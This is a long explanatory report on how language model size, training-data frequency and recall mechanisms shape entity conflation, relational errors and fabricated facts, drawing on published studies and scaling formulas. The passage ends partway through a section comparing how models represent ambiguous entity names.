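# How Model Size Affects Entity Mix-ups and Wrong Facts in Language Models

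## What counts as mixing up entities, and how it is measured

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they write text one token at a time. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods just as fluently, which researchers usually call hallucination. Some of those falsehoods are true statements attached to the wrong thing. Asked when the Parthenon in Nashville, Tennessee, was built, a model may answer "the fifth century BC", which is right for the temple in Athens but more than two thousand years too early for its American replica. Asked how King Duncan I of Scotland died, it may answer that Macbeth murdered him in his bed, as in Shakespeare's play, but the historical Duncan died in battle in 1040.

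In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had a Llama 2 chat model write a biography of Dick Hanley from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The model merged two men of that name, combining a swimmer's birth year (1936) with the death year of a figure in American football (1970). Wikipedia supports each fact, so a metric that checks facts one at a time gives the biography a perfect score even though it describes a man who never existed.

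### The basic terms

An entity is a particular person, place, work, organisation or character that a name can refer to. Chiang and Lee restrict the word to real people with a Wikipedia page, but the wider definition is needed to cover confusions between a king and a character in a play. A relation is the link between an entity and a fact about it, such as "born in" or "written by". *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual practice of writing a fact as subject, relation and object, as in (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). A question gives the subject and relation, and the correct answer is the object.

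Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion. Parametric memory is whatever a model can state from those weights alone, without a search engine or supplied documents. The model was given the passages for the Dick Hanley biography, so that example is direct evidence of how it reads supplied text and only indirect evidence about its parametric memory.

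Popularity is how often an entity appears in the training text. Most developers keep that text private, so researchers usually count Wikipedia page views instead. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this substitute using OLMo, a family of models with an open training corpus. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens and found an average rank correlation with page views of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the rarest half of those entities, it was 0.10. Part of this drop comes from looking at a narrower range of frequencies, which also lowered the correlation to 0.41 among the most frequent half. Still, page views are barely useful for ranking obscure entities, which models know least about.

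### Three kinds of wrong answer

Conflation is when a model says something about one entity that is true of a related one, such as giving the Nashville Parthenon the date of the Parthenon in Athens. A relational error is when the model has the right entity but gets a fact about it wrong, such as correctly describing the Nashville Parthenon as a replica in Tennessee but dating it to 1904. Fabrication is when the stated fact matches no relevant real entity, such as crediting the design to an architect who never lived.

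Published taxonomies use similar terms but define them differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies "Thomas Edison invented the telephone" as an entity error because the name is wrong. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) similarly defines an entity error as one that changing a single entity would fix, and a relation error as one in a verb, preposition or adjective. Such taxonomies classify errors by the words that would have to change, not by their cause. The Edison error would be conflation if the model confused the telephone with the phonograph, which Edison did invent, but not if it named Edison just because he is the most famous inventor in the training text.

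Fabrication is no easier to identify from a model's output alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. Before calling the titles fabricated, someone has to check that they don't belong to another person's dissertation.

### A test for conflation

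It takes more than one answer to show that a model mixes up two related entities, A and B. Its wrong answers about A must match the true answers about B more often than they would if the model were guessing common answers.

For this test to work, the researcher has to name B before looking at the answers, since almost any city is somebody's birthplace, and A and B must differ on the fact in question. The researcher also has to account for guesses that happen to match B. Saynova and colleagues describe models completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London so often follows "was born in", regardless of the subject. If A has a namesake from London, that habit looks like conflation. Models also guess from the name itself, answering "Sweden" for a Swedish-sounding name, and because namesakes share a name, such a guess about A may be true of B. Models favor famous answers on questions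 about more than birthplaces. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that roughly 40% to 70% of the entities models gave as wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, so some wrong answers will match a famous B by chance.

Researchers can estimate the guessing rate by asking the same question about made-up people with names of the same origin, since the model cannot have memorised anything about them. In an invented example, a model gives 200 wrong birthplaces for people with a better-known namesake, and 60 of them match the namesake's birthplace. If the model names those same cities 10% of the time for made-up people, guessing explains about 20 of the 60 matches, and the other 40 are evidence of conflation.

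*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) uses a different measure. It divides how often a model gives the popular item's answer when asked about the rarer item by how often it gives that answer when asked about the popular item itself. If these rates are 45% and 90%, the ratio is 0.5. Dividing corrects for models that never learned the popular fact and so could not have misapplied it, but it does not subtract guesses.

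Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure entity mix-ups. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows DeepSeek-V2-Lite choosing Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici. This looks like a mix-up because both women married Henry IV of France. But in the paper's "popular trap" setting, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one, so any error counts as a preference for fame. About 29% of the errors in that setting fell on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. This is not clear evidence that fame caused those errors, because Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one question set was 45.5% with famous wrong options and 44.9% with obscure ones. For that model, switching to famous options must have changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

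A good test also establishes whether the model knew the right answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. In the setting that gave only the names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. The researchers then asked about the relevant facts separately. For many of the errors, the model answered these questions correctly, so ignorance cannot explain them. The test does not show how often mix-ups would occur with open questions, because it offered only two names and every error was therefore a mix-up.

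In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test whether a model knows a fact by rewording the question. If the model answers correctly on any paraphrase that adds no hints, it knew the fact. About ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels. A model that fails on all ten may lack the fact or be unable to retrieve it.

### What "confident" can mean

People who complain about these errors often add that the model was confident, but researchers measure at least four different things that they call confidence.

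The simplest sign of confidence is wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues call an answer confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty, and they would reserve the term hallucination for confident errors, because these give the reader no warning. Few papers are this strict. In their audit of hallucination papers from five major conferences, 35% defined the term as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

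The second sense of confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents high-probability wrong answers to questions where the model has the correct knowledge. But this probability also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A study that counted everything above 0.5 as confident could therefore classify the same answers either way, depending on the prompt.

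Confidence can also be measured by how consistently a model repeats an answer. Models normally pick tokens with some randomness, so a researcher can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw 15 further samples and call an error self-consistent only if every sample means the same as the model's default answer. Saynova and colleagues instead vary the wording of the question and require a prediction to stay among the model's top three under at least five paraphrases.

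Finally, a model can state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the calibration of this signal and the other three on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. A signal is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Token probability did best, followed by agreement across samples, verbal hedges and then stated numbers. The ranking may not carry over to open questions, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a longer answer requires deciding how to combine the probabilities of its tokens.

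### Why "does scale help?" has several answers

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model are tested on the same 1,000 factual questions. The small model gets 300 right and 500 wrong, and abstains (declines to answer or responds with something like "I don't know") on 200. The large model gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
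| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 50% | 35% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 62.5% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 71% | 87.5% |

Accuracy doubles and the user sees fewer false answers, but the hallucination rate rises. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, defines this rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, out of all those it fails to get right. Models with the same accuracy can have different hallucination rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both reached 39% accuracy on the benchmark, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64% respectively. The benchmark also reports an index, from −100 to 100, that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The small invented model would score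 −20 and the large one +25.

The rate can rise from 71% to 87.5% because the questions in its denominator change, even if the large model is no more prone to guess than the small one. Suppose the large model keeps the small one's 300 correct answers and correctly answers 300 more questions, half of which the small model got wrong and half of which it abstained on. If it handles every other question as the small model did, it gives 350 wrong answers and 50 abstentions, which are the figures above.

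Conflation has the same ambiguity. If 100 of the small model's wrong answers and 90 of the large model's are mix-ups, the large model makes fewer mix-ups per question, but they account for 26% of its errors, compared with 20% of the small model's. A measure may also barely change with model size. Abdallah and colleagues report that in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose while the correlation between the chosen option's popularity and its correctness stayed between −0.82 and −0.89, meaning that more popular choices tended to be wrong. They conclude that the bias does not diminish with size, but this is weak evidence either way because they measured it in the popular-trap setting, whose design produces much of the correlation.

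### Why comparisons across sizes are hard

Developers rarely change only a model's size. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens and its 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. Comparing the two therefore involves a 27-fold difference in parameters and a sevenfold difference in training data.

The way a small model is trained may also affect how many facts it knows. Developers often train smaller models by distillation, in which a "student" learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students with 1 billion parameters. During initial training, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall of facts. In a later stage on curated text, it improved reasoning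 but slowed the learning of facts. The facts the student still lacked were mostly ones on which the teacher spread its probability widely. On those facts, distillation pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training. Later fine-tuning narrowed the gap in recall, and sometimes reversed it when the teacher was larger.

Another factor is willingness to abstain, which depends heavily on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that have no proper answer. Going from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference to how often the models abstained, whereas fine-tuning for reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average. Unanswerable questions are not the same as obscure ones, but the result suggests that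 the drop from 200 abstentions to 50 in the invented example might have nothing to do with size.

The best-controlled comparisons use models from one family trained on the same data. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo models that Mozafari and colleagues used share one corpus. Even within a family, comparing two sizes is not enough. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, found that Qwen 3 models generally became better at abstaining up to 14 billion parameters and then much worse at 32 billion, so whether scale appears to help or hurt depends on which sizes are compared.

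## How model size and fact frequency set what a model can store

A language model can work out some answers without having memorised them, such as the sum of 4,817 and 2,266 if it has learned to add. It has to memorise a birth date, because nothing else about a person determines it, and a model that hasn't stored the date can only guess. Most dates, authors and birthplaces are arbitrary in this way, so the number of weights limits how many of them a model can hold.

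### What a fact costs

Researchers measure the storage a fact needs in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, choosing among four takes two, and choosing among N takes log₂ N. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. They drew the birth dates from 67,200 possibilities, so each date takes about 16 bits. A university drawn from a list of 300 takes about 8. The working city adds nothing, because the employer's headquarters determines it. One person's facts take about 47 bits in total, not counting the name.

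Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's performance on these facts to calculate the minimum information it must store. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth, width or the number of people in the data. At that rate, an invented person takes up about 23 parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

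Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter by a different method. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained model could compress them. Writing down 100 coin flips normally takes 100 bits. If a trained model gives that exact sequence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, 40 bits are enough, so the other 60 must be in the weights. The total saving across all strings grew with the amount of data until it levelled off, and they took that maximum as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The models in their table of capacities all have fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation.

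If a 7B model has room for Wikipedia, lack of space cannot be the only reason models of that size get so many facts wrong. How much a model stores also depends heavily on how often each fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when every fact appeared 1,000 times, and 1 bit when every fact appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. By these figures, a 7B model could store 14 billion bits of facts that appeared 1,000 times in clean text, but only about 350 million bits of facts that appeared 100 times among junk.

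Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, like "wikipedia.org" before a Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The models learned to prioritise that source without being told to. Compressing a model to run it on a laptop can also reduce how much it stores. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits caused no loss of knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

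*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns can change suddenly rather than gradually, both as the model grows and as the share of fact-rich text changes. It also reports a power law relating the threshold frequency to model size.

### Facts that share the same space

Facts in a model share parameters. At every layer, the model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. Researchers treat features of that text, such as "this is about Tennessee" or "this is a temple", as directions in the space those numbers describe. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer with n dimensions representing many more than n features.

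This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the drawback is interference. If the directions for features A and B overlap slightly, activating A also activates B a little, even when B has nothing to do with the text.

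*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) uses superposition to explain why factual errors depend on both model size and fact frequency. In this account, a model retrieves a fact's signal plus interference from its overlaps with everything else the model has stored. The more often a fact appears in training, the stronger its signal. Random directions in an N-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the interference.

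Under this formula, halving interference takes four times as many dimensions. Smith and colleagues cite a measurement by Yizhou Liu and colleagues that a model's parameter count grows roughly as its width raised to the power of 2.52. If width is the relevant number of dimensions, halving interference takes about 33 times as many parameters.

Superposition doesn't explain why a model would confuse related entities in particular, because random directions make every stored fact equally likely to interfere with every other. The theory can explain why a model fails to recall the Nashville Parthenon's date, but not why the model gives the Athenian temple's date instead, which would require related entities to overlap more than unrelated ones. Smith and colleagues present superposition as a motivation for their formula rather than a proof of it, and other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

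### Size and frequency in one formula

It was already well established that frequency matters. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model answers a question more accurately when more training documents mention the entity in question, and Alex Mallen and colleagues found that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters is reliable only for popular entities. Smith and colleagues combined frequency and model size in a single equation.

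Researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each one in scholarly indexes and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record. Matching details raise the score and contradictions lower it. For example, a reference that lacks an identifier and is correct except for the year scores 0.60 instead of 1. A reference's quality, between 0 and 1, is this score multiplied by a rating of its relevance to the topic.

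One of the paper's authors co-founded SourceVerify. The other four checked its reliability without him, using human ratings of 288 references. The service never passed a reference that the raters had judged fake, and all 17 disagreements were over real papers it had failed to confirm.

The equation comes from 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

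quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature. It is a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an 8B model and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and the predicted quality is 0.26.

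| Topic | 8B | 405B | 1,600B | Parameters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.3 trillion |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 33 trillion |

A model has to be about 26 times larger to do as well on rural school dropout, the rare topic, as on climate change. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not among the 16 models used for the fit. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models tended to fall below the curve for dense models of the same total size.

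Smith and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic, but their published coefficients give 33 trillion. Rounding could account for some of the gap, because the result is very sensitive to the coefficients. Changing one from 1.48 to 1.43, well within its stated error of 0.09, gives 48 trillion. The largest model in the fit has only 405 billion parameters, so the 33 and 50 trillion estimates show little more than that the required size rises steeply.

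The equation explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in how developers train their models. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for Qwen3 8B. Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.22, which is lower than Llama 3.1 8B even though Gemma is more than three times as large.

The topic term, S, also combines the number of facts about a topic with how often each one appears, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can name any ten it has memorized out of more than a million, but asked for ten on rural school dropout, it has to find them among a few dozen. Climate change would be the easier topic even if each of its papers were as obscure as those on school dropout.

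Citation counts give cleaner evidence about frequency, because each count is for an individual paper. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models therefore also recall less-cited papers, and the same trend held across ten models from four families.

### From templates to real papers with wrong details

The kind of error also changes with size. The smallest models in the study barely recalled papers, and their references look like a citation template filled in with common words. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

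At larger sizes, more of the errors contain something real. The middle column below is what remains after subtracting the fully verified and wholly unverified references:

| Llama 3.1 model | Fully verified | In between | Wholly unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70B | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405B | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The share of references that are only partly verified falls by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. But as a share of references that were not fully verified, they rise from 40% to 54%. The 405B model gives fewer bad references, but those it gives are more likely to resemble a real publication. These are harder to catch because a quick search may find the real paper and seem to confirm the citation.

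Smith and colleagues do not break the middle group down by model, and the group combines two kinds of reference. SourceVerify labelled some as real papers with an error, and in the human check all 61 of these were real. It could not settle the others, and the raters judged 52 of those 66 not to be real. The table therefore can't show how the number of real papers with wrong details changes with model size. The study also did not trace where the wrong details came from, so it cannot separate conflation from guessing.

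### Newer models of the same size

Developers have become much better at getting performance out of small models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu) tested whether small models have also become better at storing facts. His benchmark originally had 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system or colleague associated with that person.

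Across the 93 open models Li tested, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. The gain was 30 points on questions at the fourth difficulty level, but 7 on the easiest and 2 on the hardest, where the best models got 22% to 28% right. Li's fit is tighter than Smith and colleagues' partly because Li averaged over more than a thousand questions per model, while their equation predicts the result for each topic separately.

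Release date made almost no difference to accuracy at a fixed size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month after accounting for size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. Even at the top of that range, matching the effect of a tenfold increase in size would take four years. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. A recent small model may therefore reason far better than an older one of the same size but know about as many obscure facts.

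Li designed the benchmark to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but those estimates have proved less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and that the scoring code did not match the paper's description. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The finding of no trend over time held in every test they ran. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, and the figures above come from the revised version.

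Li's method of choosing questions may make the benefit of size look more uniform than it is. He used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels, and discarded the roughly 15% that broke the expected order, including those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. He reasoned that the discarded questions were probably ambiguous, but they could also include cases in which the larger model had learned about a more famous entity and gave that entity's answer.

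Li also removed most questions that could involve namesakes. He left out researchers with certain common types of name, added a country or other detail to questions about places and institutions, and later cut 59 researchers who had a well-cited namesake. These steps are sensible for measuring how much a model knows, because a question that only gives the name "Putnam" doesn't identify which Putnam it means. But because of them, we can learn little from the 16-point gain about whether larger models are better at telling namesakes apart. Even after the early filters, and controlling for citations, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 23% of the time and those with unique names 45% of the time.

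### The fact has to be frequent, not just the entity

Li's questions about institutions and places separate an entity's fame from the frequency of a particular fact about it. Fame helped models much more with names than with years. For entities with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 30% of the name questions and 26% of the year questions correctly. For entities with articles in at least 16, they answered 73% of the name questions and 47% of the year questions correctly.

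Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but few give its opening date. Differences between types of entity fit this explanation: models were more accurate on the founding years of journals than the journals' fame would predict, and much less accurate on those of towns. Weather, sport and traffic reports often mention towns but rarely give their founding dates. The explanation is plausible, but Li could not count how often each fact appeared in the training text.

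A model is prone to relational errors when its training data mentions an entity often but rarely gives its founding date. The model can recognise the entity and describe it fluently, but has had little chance to learn the date. Many wrong founding years also seem plausible. Models answered 37% to 47% of the year questions incorrectly, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Frequency is not the only possible cause. A more common fact may overshadow a rare one, or a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored.

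When a model lacks a fact, whether it guesses or abstains depends heavily on its developer. On obscure questions, the smaller Gemma models had hallucination rates of 89% to 97%, while Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. GPT-4.1 and its mini version had rates of 98% to 99%, but the later GPT-5 mini and nano had rates of only 3% to 4%. Li scores abstentions and false answers the same way when measuring accuracy, so his main result does not show whether larger models give fewer false answers.

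### When two models make the same mistake

If models err by giving a famous entity's answer for an obscure one, separately trained models should often make the same mistake, because the same entity is famous in each model's training data. For pairs of models, Li took the questions about obscure entities that both had answered wrongly, excluding abstentions, and calculated the share on which their answers were identical.

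GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share the same underlying weights, gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. For models from different companies, the median rate was zero and the average was 2%. One exception was Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which gave the same wrong answers as several unrelated models 36% to 50% of the time. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text written by other models. Some of these comparisons rest on few questions, such as the 21 that both GPT-5 and Grok-4 answered wrongly.

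On these questions, most wrong answers look like each model's own guesses rather than a confusion that all models share. This is only weak evidence about conflation in general, because Li had removed most of the questions that a model could get wrong by confusing the subject with a namesake, and because founding-year questions have so many possible wrong answers that two independent guesses seldom match. A fair test would use questions whose subject has one famous entity that it could easily be confused with.

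### Errors on facts the model has read

None of these studies of released models can show whether the correct answer was in a model's training data. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by controlling all the training data. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters only on facts written as a subject, relation and object, with each fact appearing once per pass through the data. They then gave each model a subject and relation and counted any object that did not match the training data as a hallucination. The models could not abstain, so the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers.

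With a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less. Training a model of the same size on more facts, for the same number of passes, raised its hallucination rate. More ordinary text usually improves a model, probably because it repeats facts and contains patterns that carry over between documents, but most facts here had to be memorised separately. On facts missing from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

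The largest model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time after 200 passes through a set of about 6.5 million facts. Lack of space is an unlikely explanation, because even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 1.6 billion parameters has about 250 bits for each fact, and a birth date needs 16. Much of the error came from sampling tokens at random. When Hron and colleagues made the model always choose the most probable token instead, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model also named fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

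Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to catch each model's remaining errors. The strongest detectors were copies of the model itself, retrained to judge whether an answer was wrong. The researchers measured each detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags. The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two measures, was lower for larger models, and the researchers concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

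Part of that decline occurs because the larger model makes fewer errors, and precision falls as errors become rarer. The paper, however, treats the score as independent of the error rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 94% of the flags will be correct. If only 5% are wrong, about 46% will be, even though the detector is just as good at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a larger model's errors look more like its correct answers. Still, a larger share of the detector's warnings about the larger model will be false alarms, which matters to anyone relying on them.

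## How a model recalls a fact, and why a mix-up looks like knowledge from the inside

A stored fact is useful only if the model can recall it when asked an ordinary question. Researchers have studied this recall using short prompts about a single fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Their findings also help explain why some wrong answers are hard to tell from correct ones, even for someone who can inspect every number inside the network.

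### One prompt, layer by layer

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that each add something to them. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones through many separate units called heads. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the representation of the prompt's last token, here "by". Whatever the model has stored about Beats Music must therefore affect that representation, and only attention can carry information there from the name.

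Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. In their main method, attention blocking, they stopped information from certain words passing directly to the last position across a run of neighbouring layers, then measured how much the probability of the answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on information passing between those positions in those layers.

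Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where the early layers add information about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's representation pointed to words such as Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark, none of them in the name. Nearly half of the 50 words a subject's representation favoured most appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The MLPs added most of this information. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

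The last position then picks up the relation ("is owned by") and, a few layers later, the subject. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, while blocking the name itself in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer. Before that, the answer is one of many pieces of information in the subject's representation, where it ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In 68% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in the update that at least one attention layer added to the last position. In many of the others, an MLP layer did this or the researchers found no single layer that did, so attention is the main route to an answer but not the only one.

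Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar route in two newer models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. However, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

Another method, activation patching, tests what a representation contains. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the numbers at one token and layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, did this with 500 pairs of questions that used a common and a rare name for the same entity, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma 2 2B was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name.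 Copying the representation of the common name's last token into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole difference. On those questions the model had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it when given the rare name.

### Where another entity's facts could get in

Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so their results don't show how a mix-up happens, but they do suggest several places where it could start.

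To continue the prompt "The Parthenon in Nashville was completed in", a model's early layers have to combine "Parthenon" and "Nashville" into a representation of one building. If they combine them poorly, the MLPs may add facts about the temple in Athens, which is what "the Parthenon" refers to in most of the training text. The later layers can then work correctly and still produce an ancient date.

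Even when the model has the right subject, enrichment may also bring in related things. In GPT-2, the top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Thailand and Bangkok as well as Indonesia and Jakarta. This does no harm if the upper layers pick out the right word, but it makes a wrong capital available when the model looks up a fact about him. Representations can only be approximately translated into words, so a list like this gives a hint about what the model could confuse but doesn't show that it confused anything.

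The upper layers can also extract the wrong fact about the right person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago in the training text, and in the paper's example the same association gives the correct answer when the prompt is about where he studied. In this report's terms, this is a relational error and not a conflation, but a model could produce either one through the same steps as a correct answer.

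### Do models keep similar entities apart?

If the errors start with the model's representation of the subject, models should sometimes represent two different entities in nearly the same way. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using about 165,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. Some mentions were ambiguous, such as "Oxford", which can be a city, a university or a town in Mississippi. Some entities had several names, such as the New Zealand rugby team known as both "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori".

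The researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the representation of the name from the second copy, so that the model had already processed the words that follow the name. They averaged each entity's representations to find its centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. The score, which is 1 at best, is high when the mentions assigned to a centre belong to one entity and few of that entity's mentions are assigned elsewhere. The table gives the results for each model's best layer, averaged across levels of difficulty. FastText, the baseline, gives each word the same representation in every sentence.

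| Model | One name, several entities | One entity, several names |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

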